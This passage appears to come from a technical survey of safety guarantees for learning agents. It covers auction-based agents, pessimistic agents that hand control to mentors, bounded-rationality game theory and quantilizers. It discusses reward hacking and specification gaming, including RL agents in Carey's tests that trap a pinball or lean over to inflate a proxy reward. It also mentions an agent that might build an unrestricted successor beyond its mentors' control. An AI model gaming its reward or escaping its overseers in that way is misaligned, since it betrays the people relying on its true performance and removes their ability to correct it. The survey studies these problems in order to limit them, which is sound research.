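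Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses. In each round, the highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. Hypotheses can't bid more than they own, so those that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5, and a reliable rival promises 0.6. The unreliable hypothesis has to bid more than 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.1 each time. If its allowance in round n is 1/n, it receives about 14.4 in the first million rounds and can win fewer than 150 times.

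The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it covers. But all its guarantees concern the long run, and none limits how long it may take to choose well. It also aims only for the immediate reward in each round.

The tests become rarer but may never stop, which creates a safety problem. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the button that floods the town and promises a reward of 1. An agent whose estimates stay below 1 has to keep pressing that button from time to time, regardless of the damage. Asymptotically optimal agents have a similar problem. Excluding the hypothesis from the class helps only if no other hypothesis recommends the same button.

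### Plans and dangers the agent cannot represent

A restricted class can prevent some harm, because an agent can't plan with what it can't represent. *General agents contain world models* proves a version of this claim. Its theorem concerns agents that achieve every goal of up to n successive steps with a probability within a fraction δ of the best possible. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

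√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, one goal might be met if an action has a certain result at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other if it has that result more than 30 times. A competent agent usually picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability of that result is above or below 30%. For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075.

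So if an agent's hypothesis class contains no accurate model of its environment, the agent can't be reliably competent at long tasks there. It is therefore less likely to succeed at harmful plans that require many steps and adapting to events, but it might still carry out a harmful sequence of actions it has learned by rote. The paper also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without a world model. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons could flood a town without having a model of the dam that one of them opens.

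A competent agent may also know very little about rare dangers. With the same n and δ, the estimated probability of a one-in-10,000 event can be off by 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability itself. The error bound falls to the size of the probability only if the agent is competent at goals about 22,000 steps deep. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover environments where some damage is permanent.

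Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a related problem in which people and AI systems exchange messages until their estimates of a set of objectives roughly agree. In one version, the agents have limited computation and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi proves that for any method in the family of sampling-tree protocols, there is a case where two agents' beliefs differ by an amount ν and they need on the order of 1/ν samples before sending the first message. The difference may concern a single rare state, and ν can be as small as about e^(−D), where D is the number of possible states. With 50 states, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. If the agents have unlimited computation, the number of messages Nayebi's method needs grows only in proportion to D.

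Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of states, and that overseers should concentrate on the parts that matter most for safety. This is stronger than the sampling result, which shows only that some cases are this hard. The hard case is deliberately constructed, and its agents can learn about beliefs only by sampling. An engineer, by contrast, can discover that a button opens the gates of a dam by tracing the wires, without first observing a flood.

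### Safety from pessimistic hypotheses

Agents can also avoid dangers they can't identify if they treat anything new as possibly disastrous. Ebtekar and Cohen base their "Golden Handcuffs" agent on this idea. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers worlds in which the reward can fall to −L, a large negative number. Its class of hypotheses includes every environment that a computer program can simulate, and shorter programs start with more weight. Some of these programs match everything the agent has seen so far, but give a reward of −L forever once a particular new event occurs. The agent can't rule these programs out until that event occurs.

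If the agent gives such worlds a total probability of p, then the value it expects is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever this value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, it does so once p reaches 0.002. In the two-button example, "the first press of the right-hand button" is a short description, so programs that turn disastrous at that point have considerable weight. If L is large enough, the agent does not press the button, even though it knows nothing about dams or towns.

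This protection depends on how briefly a program can describe the event. Each extra bit in the shortest description doubles the L that the theorem requires, so an event that takes 30 more bits to describe needs an L about a billion times larger. The agent then also hands over control more often. The expected number of steps on which it does so for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this comes to about 6.9 million steps over the agent's whole existence.

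The agent also hands control to mentors at random so that it can learn from them. At step t, it starts a handover with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under a mentor's control approaches zero slowly. With γ = 0.99, it is still about a quarter after a billion steps.

Here safety comes from a larger class of hypotheses, so a designer who removed the pessimistic programs to save computation would also remove the protection. The full agent is impossible to compute, so any practical version has to leave some hypotheses out. The guarantee requires safe mentors and a class that includes the true environment. Because the agent treats good and bad surprises alike, it may be unable to achieve results that its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who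 then took control might be unable to stop the successor.

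## Games between players with limited computation

The guarantees so far concern a single agent in its environment. When several agents interact, the effect of limiting one agent's computation depends on the others, and limiting all of them can leave each one better off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times.

### Why perfect reasoners defect

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives a player these payoffs:

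| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

If both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100, because no later round depends on what they do. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every round back to round 1. Two perfect reasoners therefore get 100 points each, while two players who always cooperated would get 300 each. Halpern and Pass (2014) note in *Algorithmic Rationality* that people in experiments often cooperate throughout. They find it hard to call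 this irrational when it earns so much more than supposedly rational play.

### Machines that cannot count to the last round

One way to limit the players is to make each of them choose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's last action. The machine's size is its number of states. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states.

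The best reply to tit for tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, which scores 301 points. Any earlier defection gains 1 point at once but loses 3 in the next round, when tit for tat copies it.

A machine needs 100 states to carry out this best reply. Its input is the same in each of the first 99 rounds, because the opponent always cooperates. If it were in the same state in rounds 20 and 50, it would keep repeating the same 30-round loop and never reach the state that defects. So it needs a different state for each of those 99 rounds and one more to defect. A smaller machine that ever defects against tit for tat has to do so before the last round, which leaves it with at most 299 points. Two copies of tit for tat are then in equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) credits the economist Abraham Neyman with this resolution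 of the paradox, which works for machines with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

Cooperation can also survive among machines that are large enough to count the rounds. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, summarises Neyman's 1985 result for a game of n rounds. If both machines have between n^(1/k) and nᵏ states, and the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. With k = 10, for example, the machines can have up to n¹⁰ states and each player can still average more than 2.9.

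Giving the machines something else to remember can keep them from counting rounds. Course slides in the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outline a version by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. The players first exchange "business cards", which are random strings of moves, and then even out any difference in score. After that they cooperate for long stretches, and between stretches each player has to play back a combination of the two cards. A player who gets it wrong faces defection for the rest of the game. There are 1,024 possible cards of ten moves, so a machine that also counted 1,000 rounds for every card would need about a million states. A machine limited to fewer states can remember the card or count the rounds, but not both.

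Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also found roughly where this stops working. If both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. But if at least one machine has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where

c = ε / (12(1 + ε)),

then for large enough n there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and a game of 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 6 × 10²² states, so the bound can be extremely loose and still matter.

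These theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that players will reach one. Two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium, and so are many pairs of machines that earn very unequal payoffs. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, under similar limits on size, long games can support almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can secure alone, such as 1.2 for one player and 3.6 for the other. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of cooperation depends on "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern, which would collapse if players sometimes misread each other's moves.

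Cooperation also benefits only the players. If two shops play this game by setting prices, they cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

### Charging for states

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of limiting computation in games to Neyman, and the idea of penalizing it to Ariel Rubinstein. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), the game repeats forever. Each player wants a machine that achieves the highest average payoff and, among those that do, prefers the one with the fewest states.

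This small change undermines the familiar strategies for sustaining cooperation. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Neither machine ever enters its punishment state, so each player can save a state by switching to a machine that always cooperates. If one player does so, the other can then defect without being punished. Tit for tat fails for the same reason.

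A player can keep a punishment state by using it at the start. Rubinstein's example is a machine with two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects, and moves to Cooperative only if the other player also defects. It then cooperates until the other player defects, which returns it to Showoff. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever, so each averages a payoff of 3 per round. Against this machine, a one-state machine that always defects averages 2.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0, so neither player gains by switching to a simpler machine.

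After the first round, however, neither player needs Showoff any more. Rubinstein's 1986 solution requires each machine to remain the best choice throughout the game, which rules out lasting cooperation. The players can still do better than constant defection by taking turns to exploit each other, for an average of 2 each. Lasting cooperation fails because the players drop the capacity to punish that it depended on, not because they outgrow their limits.

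Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, replace the tie-breaking rule with a real charge λ for each state in every round. They consider machines that defect N times before cooperating, and prove that lasting cooperation is possible in a Nash equilibrium only up to a charge of

max over N of (N(R − P) − (T − R)) / (N(N + 1)).

Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. With the payoffs above, the fraction is (2N − 1)/(N(N + 1)), which has a maximum of 0.5 at N = 1 and N = 2. The case N = 1 is Rubinstein's Showoff machine, which earns 3 − 2λ. A player who always defects earns 2.5 − λ, and the two are equal when λ = 0.5. If the deduction for each state is more than 2 points per round, constant defection is the only equilibrium. Under Rubinstein's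 stricter solution, any positive deduction rules out lasting cooperation.

The conclusion also depends on how players may randomise. Hernández and Solan (2014) prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff but players can use mixed automata, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least the minimum it can guarantee itself is again an equilibrium payoff.

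### Machine games

Halpern and Pass generalise the idea of a charge. In their machine games, each player chooses a program, and the computation it uses lowers the player's utility, as it does for the agent with the prime-number problem. Using random numbers may also lower a player's utility.

Machine games may have no Nash equilibrium, although ordinary finite games always have one if players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player loses 1 point for using a program that picks a fixed move and 2 points for using one that randomises. Against an opponent who picks all three moves equally often, every fixed move has an expected score of 0 before this deduction, so a player does one point better by not randomising. But the opponent can then switch to the move that beats the fixed one, which gives the first player a reason to switch as well, and the switching never ends.

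The problem remains if randomising is free but time is limited. A program that tosses at most T fair coins can give a move only a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, where m is a whole number, so the probability is never exactly one third. It can come very close, so the players can reach a near-equilibrium in which neither would gain much by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists under certain conditions, such as free randomisation. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that in repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play needs randomness proportional to the number of rounds.

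Machine games also give a simpler explanation for cooperation over a known number of rounds. A player who wants to exploit tit for tat by defecting in round 100 has to keep track of the round number, and Halpern and Pass's model lowers the player's payoff for using that memory. If a point in each round is worth 95% of a point in the round before, the extra point from defecting in round 100 is worth 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006 points, at the start. If keeping count lowers the payoff by more than that, the player does better to keep cooperating.

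Tit for tat remains an equilibrium under a penalty for the memory needed to count rounds, but not under Rubinstein's penalty for every state. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which computations the model penalizes.

### How people play

Models of human players usually limit how accurately people respond or how far they reason about each other. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In this model, players choose better options more often than worse ones and correctly anticipate how often the others make mistakes.

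Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested a prediction that separates noisy best reply from Nash equilibrium. In their 2001 experiments, two players faced a version of matching pennies, in which one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When the prizes were symmetrical, about half the players in one role chose a particular option. When Goeree and Holt raised one of that role's prizes for the option from 80 cents to $3.20, 96% chose it. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, because these players' choices have to keep the opponent indifferent, while noisy best reply predicts a shift in this direction. But noisy best reply can fit any behaviour in a single game if a modeller may pick any pattern of noise, so a test doesn't mean much unless the theory is restricted first.

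Level-k models drop the assumption that players anticipate each other correctly. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. In one game, a large group of people each guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players guess about 33 and level-2 players about 22. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, first-round guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and they fell as people repeated the game. The best guess in that first round was about 25, so a perfect reasoner who guessed 0 because they assumed everyone else was perfect would have lost.

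These findings support describing people as using one or two steps of reasoning in an unfamiliar game. But the level that fits a person's choices often changes from one kind of game to another, so the findings don't show that each person has a fixed level.

### Low regret and total cost

The clearest positive result holds even if players never reach an equilibrium. Computer scientists measure how much selfish choices can raise total cost with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. But Halpern reports that finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general, so players with limited computation may never reach one. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2008 that, for several classes of games, the same worst-case bounds hold as long as players keep their regret low. Tim Roughgarden then gave a general argument,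 which he called smoothness, for when the bounds extend to such players.

Suppose drivers choose routes through a network every day. If x cars use a road, each takes ax + b minutes to travel it, where a and b are nonnegative constants for that road. Let C(s) be the total travel time when the drivers choose routes s, and let s* be the routes that minimize this total.

Suppose one driver switches from their route in s to their route in s*, while nobody else moves. Each road on the new route then carries at most x + 1 cars. If x* drivers use the road in s*, and we add up the times of all these separate switches, the road contributes at most

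x*(a(x + 1) + b).

For whole numbers that aren't negative, it is always true that

x*(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)(x*)² + (1/3)x².

With x* = 1, for example, the inequality reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number. Applying it to each road and adding up gives the smoothness condition:

Σ Cᵢ(driver i alone switches to s*) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).

Now let the drivers choose routes for many days. A driver's regret is the difference between their actual travel time and the time they would have had by always taking the best single route, given what the others did. Their route in s* is one of the routes in this comparison. So on an average day, each driver's time is at most what it would have been on that route plus their daily regret. Let r be the sum of all the drivers' average daily regrets. Adding over drivers gives

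average C ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)(average C) + r,

and therefore

average C ≤ (5/2)C(s*) + (3/2)r.

As regret per day shrinks to zero, the average total time can't stay above 2.5 times the minimum. If 100 drivers each have an average regret of 0.1 minutes, their combined regret r is 10 minutes, which raises the limit on average total time by only 15 minutes.

Keeping regret low takes little computation. A standard method gives every route a weight, reduces the weights of slow routes each day and picks a route at random in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 routes, and travel times scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected average regret after 10,000 days is at most about 0.019. The driver needs to know how long each route would have taken, but doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do.

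The factor of 5/2 can't be improved, as an example with three drivers shows. Each driver has two roads of their own, and a road takes as many minutes as it has cars. If all three use their own roads, each travels for 2 minutes. But each can also take a route over both of the next driver's roads and one of the previous driver's. If all three do this, each travels for 5 minutes. A driver who alone switches back to their own roads would also take 5 minutes, so nobody has any regret, yet the total is 15 minutes instead of 6.

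If each driver makes up a negligible share of the traffic, the bound for linear delays falls to 4/3, a result that Halpern credits to Roughgarden and Éva Tardos. They also showed that no bound holds for all networks if delays can rise faster than linearly. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes xᵈ hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and travels for an hour, with zero regret whatever the value of d. With d = 1, the best split sends half the drivers down each road and cuts the average to 45 minutes, which gives the ratio of 4/3. With d = 100, sending 4.5% of the drivers to the first road cuts the average to just over 3 minutes, so the average trip under selfish choices is about 18 times as long.

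The ceiling therefore depends on how delays grow with traffic as well as on how the players behave. It applies to the drivers' total time, so it is a safety guarantee only against harm included in that total, which leaves out harm such as exhaust fumes in the towns along the road.

### When one player can compute more

Extra computation for one player changes the outcome of some games very little. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which using memory lowers one player's payoff but not the other's. In one equilibrium, the first player uses tit for tat, and the second cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds with the payoffs above, the first player totals 297 and the second 301. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's theorem also supports this, since it requires a limit on only one of the two machines.

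The same kind of advantage can determine the result in matching pennies, where one player wins a point if the pennies match and loses a point if they don't. Players of equal ability average 0. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* presents results by Elchanan Ben-Porath for the case where this player has a machine with n states and the opponent has a larger one. If the larger machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the player with the smaller machine can still average close to 0 by choosing a random sequence of n moves and repeating it. But if the opponent has at least e^(Kn) states, for some K greater than ln 2, it can test guesses about the smaller machine's pattern until one works. The smaller player's average then falls towards −1, the worst possible result, as n grows. If the smaller machine has 50 states, the opponent needs more than about 10¹⁵ states to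 do this.

The smaller player's limit is the same in both cases. Its losses depend on the size of the other machine, so nobody could predict them from the smaller player's design alone.

An advantage can also affect which player gives way. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of six and eight drones in which each drone had to swap places with the one opposite. A parameter set how far each drone could move from a default policy towards the best reply, as in a softmax choice rule. When one drone had a lower setting than the others, it climbed out of the way and took a longer path. When its setting was higher, it made the others move aside and flew almost straight.

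Rubinstein describes a seller who profits from a difference in how well two buyers spot price patterns. Both buyers must make a trip that costs them 3 before they learn the day's price. One values the service at 6 and can spot patterns that depend on the last three prices. The other values it at 4 and can use the last four. With a constant price, the seller earns at most 3 a day. The seller can earn 3.5 a day by switching between prices of 5 and 1 in a 16-day cycle that is predictable from the last four prices but looks random from the last three. The first buyer expects an average price of 3 and comes every day, while the second comes only when the price is 1. If both buyers were equally good at spotting patterns, the scheme would gain nothing. In this example, neither buyer is worse off than at a constant price of 3, because the extra profit comes from serving the second buyer.

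The traffic bound is more robust. A driver who uses a better computer to shorten their own trip has low or negative regret, so the ceiling on total time still applies, although the other drivers may bear more of that total. A saboteur who accepts 10 minutes of regret a day to block others raises the ceiling by at most 15 minutes. In this game the transmission premise holds with a known constant, even for a player with different aims, as long as somebody can limit that player's regret, but there is no such limit for a saboteur who doesn't care how long their own trip takes.

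The bound also holds for any number of days, which meets part of the persistence premise. But it assumes that each driver controls one car and that the roads stay the same. If a driver can use extra computation to take over other cars or close a road, the bound no longer applies, and the worst case may be far higher than 2.5 times the minimum.

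## Quantilizers: limits on how strongly an agent selects

The bound on total travel time holds for one kind of game, and only while the drivers keep their regret low. Limiting how strongly a single agent selects gives a more general bound on harm, which holds for any goal and any amount of computation.

### Choosing among random draws

Suppose an agent receives N options, drawn independently from a base distribution, and has to choose one of them. A random draw is harmful with probability p. The agent can choose a harmful option only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, so

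P(harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

If one option in 100,000 is harmful and the agent chooses from 100 random draws, the chance of harm is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit holds even if the agent has a perfect model of the world, has unlimited time to choose, and prefers the harmful options.

The same argument bounds the expected amount of harm. If harm can't be negative, the option the agent chooses does no more harm than all N draws combined, so its expected harm is at most N times that of a single draw.

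One can also measure this kind of selection in bits. Choosing one of N draws takes log₂ N bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 draws. Each additional bit at most doubles the risk.

Best-of-N sampling from a language model selects in this way, though the scorer is often imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the method can only return answers the base model could have produced. Whether it finds a rare way to cheat depends on how often the base model produces that cheat and how many samples are drawn.

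### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer builds a similar limit into the agent's decision rule. A q-quantilizer ranks the options by proxy utility and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution D. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The probability that it picks option a is

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

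An option that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to options that the base distribution contains. Since a quantilizer makes every option it keeps 1/q times as likely, it applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is also its KL divergence from the base distribution.

For example, suppose the base distribution contains four plans. An ordinary plan scores 1 and has a probability of 90%, a good plan scores 2 and has 9%, and an excellent plan scores 3 and has 0.999%. A harmful plan has the remaining 0.001%, and it scores 4 but does 100 points of damage that the score does not count.

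| q | Chance of the harmful plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 3.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 3.10 | −6.90 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 4.00 | −96.00 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.01 nearly triples the score at little risk. Reducing it further to 0.001 adds only 0.01 to the score but raises the expected damage from 0.1 to 1. *Embedded Agency* compares this setting to a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The average score in the table keeps rising as q falls, so an operator who watched only the score would see no reason to stop reducing it.

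An agent can approximate a quantilizer without listing every option. It can draw 10,000 options, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. Each draw then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the final choice. If each draw is harmful with probability p, the expected number of harmful draws is 10,000p, so the chance of harm is at most 10,000p/100 = 100p, the same ceiling as for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.01.

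### Why expected cost rises by at most 1/q

The proof takes one line. A quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The agent doesn't use c to choose, so this bound holds even for costs that neither the agent nor its designer has thought of. Setting c to 1 for harmful options and 0 for the rest bounds the chance of harm. With p = 1 in 100,000 and q = 0.01, the bound is again 1 in 1,000.

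Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy utility. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the cost lies in that option, the rule's expected cost exceeds the ceiling. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost function must therefore give each option a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy utility within that limit because it gives the options with the highest proxy utility as much probability as allowed before moving to lower ones.

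An agent that keeps the best of 100 draws, for instance, also multiplies risk by at most 100. In the four-plan example, it picks the harmful plan almost exactly as often as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But its average score is 2.63, compared with the quantilizer's 3.00, because more than a third of the time none of the 100 draws is better than the good plan.

An agent that always takes the same option can have a far worse guarantee than a quantilizer. If a million options are equally likely under the base distribution, always choosing one makes that option a million times as likely. This applies even to an agent that maximises a mixture of its score and its similarity to human behaviour, if a single action scores best on that mixture.

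### When hidden rewards can be positive

Under Taylor's guarantee, everything the proxy leaves out counts as a harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the analysis to cases where the proxy also leaves out benefits. The agent knows an explicit reward U, and its true performance is U plus a hidden reward I. It also has demonstrations of the task, which serve as the base distribution and have an average hidden reward of at least −k. In other words, a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but mostly meets it when demonstrating the task.

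If the hidden reward never exceeds some limit c, which is zero or more, then

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

With c = 0, this is Taylor's original guarantee. In the four-plan example, k is 0.001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets at least 3.00 − 0.10 = 2.90. Carey shows that a quantilizer with some value of q always has the best worst-case guarantee in this setting. A strategy that ever uses an option missing from the demonstrations has no worst-case guarantee.

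The guarantee weakens quickly if ordinary actions have hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of demonstrations have a hidden reward of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden reward of −99. The average hidden reward is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful ones have the highest explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those and gets a hidden reward of −99 every time. MIRI, the institute where Taylor did this work, acknowledged in 2015 that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

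Quantilizers no longer have the best guarantee if hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses can't exceed c. An agent that maximises U is then guaranteed at least max U − c, and one that imitates the demonstrations is guaranteed at least their average explicit reward minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts.

If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy uses some options more often than the demonstrator did and others less often. A huge hidden harm in an overused option and a matching benefit in an underused one would cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the agent's behaviour. So the case for quantilizing is strongest for narrow tasks, where ordinary actions are unlikely to do much good beyond what the designer has specified.

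### Tests in simple games

Carey tested quantilizers in three modified games, each with an explicit reward that an agent could exploit.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the explicit reward is how far right it is. Carey used 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the explicit reward is how far it leans. There were 3,835 demonstrations, recorded by Carey and a volunteer. (The two contributions Carey lists add up to 3,735.)
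- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the score in the game, but a player can raise it by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated the time the ball spent there as a hidden cost and used 380 demonstrations from a public dataset.

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them over five random seeds with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and an agent trained to maximise the explicit reward. The maximiser exploited the explicit reward in all three games and scored poorly on the true reward. For example, the pinball agent trapped the ball, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in every game.

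Quantilizers were less successful against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The pinball result was unexpected, because pinball is the only one of the three games in which the hidden reward has an upper limit and the theory gives a guarantee.

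Carey suggests that results may fall short of the theory because the networks learn from a sample of the base distribution and only approximate the choices of a true quantilizer. The top 1% of 380 pinball games, for instance, is about four games, which is very little for a network to learn from.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see a false reward in some states, such as a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The paper's version of a quantilizer explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ and stays there.

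Suppose a share s of the states is corrupt, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at least a share 1 − δ of states have an observed reward above δ. At most s/(1 − δ) of the states the agent chooses from are then corrupt, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √s, which gives a reward of at least (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step in the long run, while an ordinary reinforcement learner may lose almost everything. The result requires many high-reward states and an agent that can reach any state and stay there.

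Everitt and colleagues compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a small test on a grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
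|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it earns almost nothing when it settles on the corrupt tile.

Randomness doesn't help if the agent randomizes over the wrong things. Everitt and colleagues describe a world where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that occasionally acts at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks at random between the two states avoids it half the time. Sampling among policies has a similar weakness, because most high-scoring policies may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general agent that favours policies whose reward comes from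 many different states, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

### Is the base distribution safe?

A quantilizer multiplies the risk in its base distribution, so the guarantee is useful only if that distribution is already safe. Taylor suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. By contrast, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes, and its power-seeking results apply to them.

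A quantilizer with a human base distribution is unlikely to build a maximiser if people would rarely build one to do their work. Random sampling makes a satisficer unlikely to build one too. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize.

In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people, and its mistakes matter more in a quantilizer than they would if the model were used alone. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's outputs is something no person would do. With q = 0.01, these outputs could make up to 10% of the quantilizer's choices if they score well.

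Showing that a base distribution is safe enough also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it causes a certain harm no more than once in 100,000 decisions, a tester needs to see about 300,000 independent decisions without an incident. Some harms, such as those that take years to appear, may not show up in such a test.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any state's reward could be false in any way, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. A trusted base distribution is one way to supply the missing information.

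### Useful plans may be rare

The limit on selection applies to good plans as well as harmful ones. If a good plan has base probability g, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most g/q. Suppose people would come up with a particular cure for a disease once in a million attempts, and with a harmful plan once in 100,000. To be likely to choose the cure, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million. The upper bound on the probability of the harmful plan is then about 10, and since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. A quantilizer therefore offers useful protection only when good plans are much more common in the base distribution than harmful ones.

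Research on language models suggests that this condition holds for some tasks but not others. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a central premise of current training methods, which is that the base model already produces optimal answers reasonably often. How well best-of-N sampling works also depends on how often the base model does this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) identifies a "base model barrier" for a family of training methods. Beyond a level of accuracy that depends on the base model, the number of answers these methods must generate and score grows exponentially.

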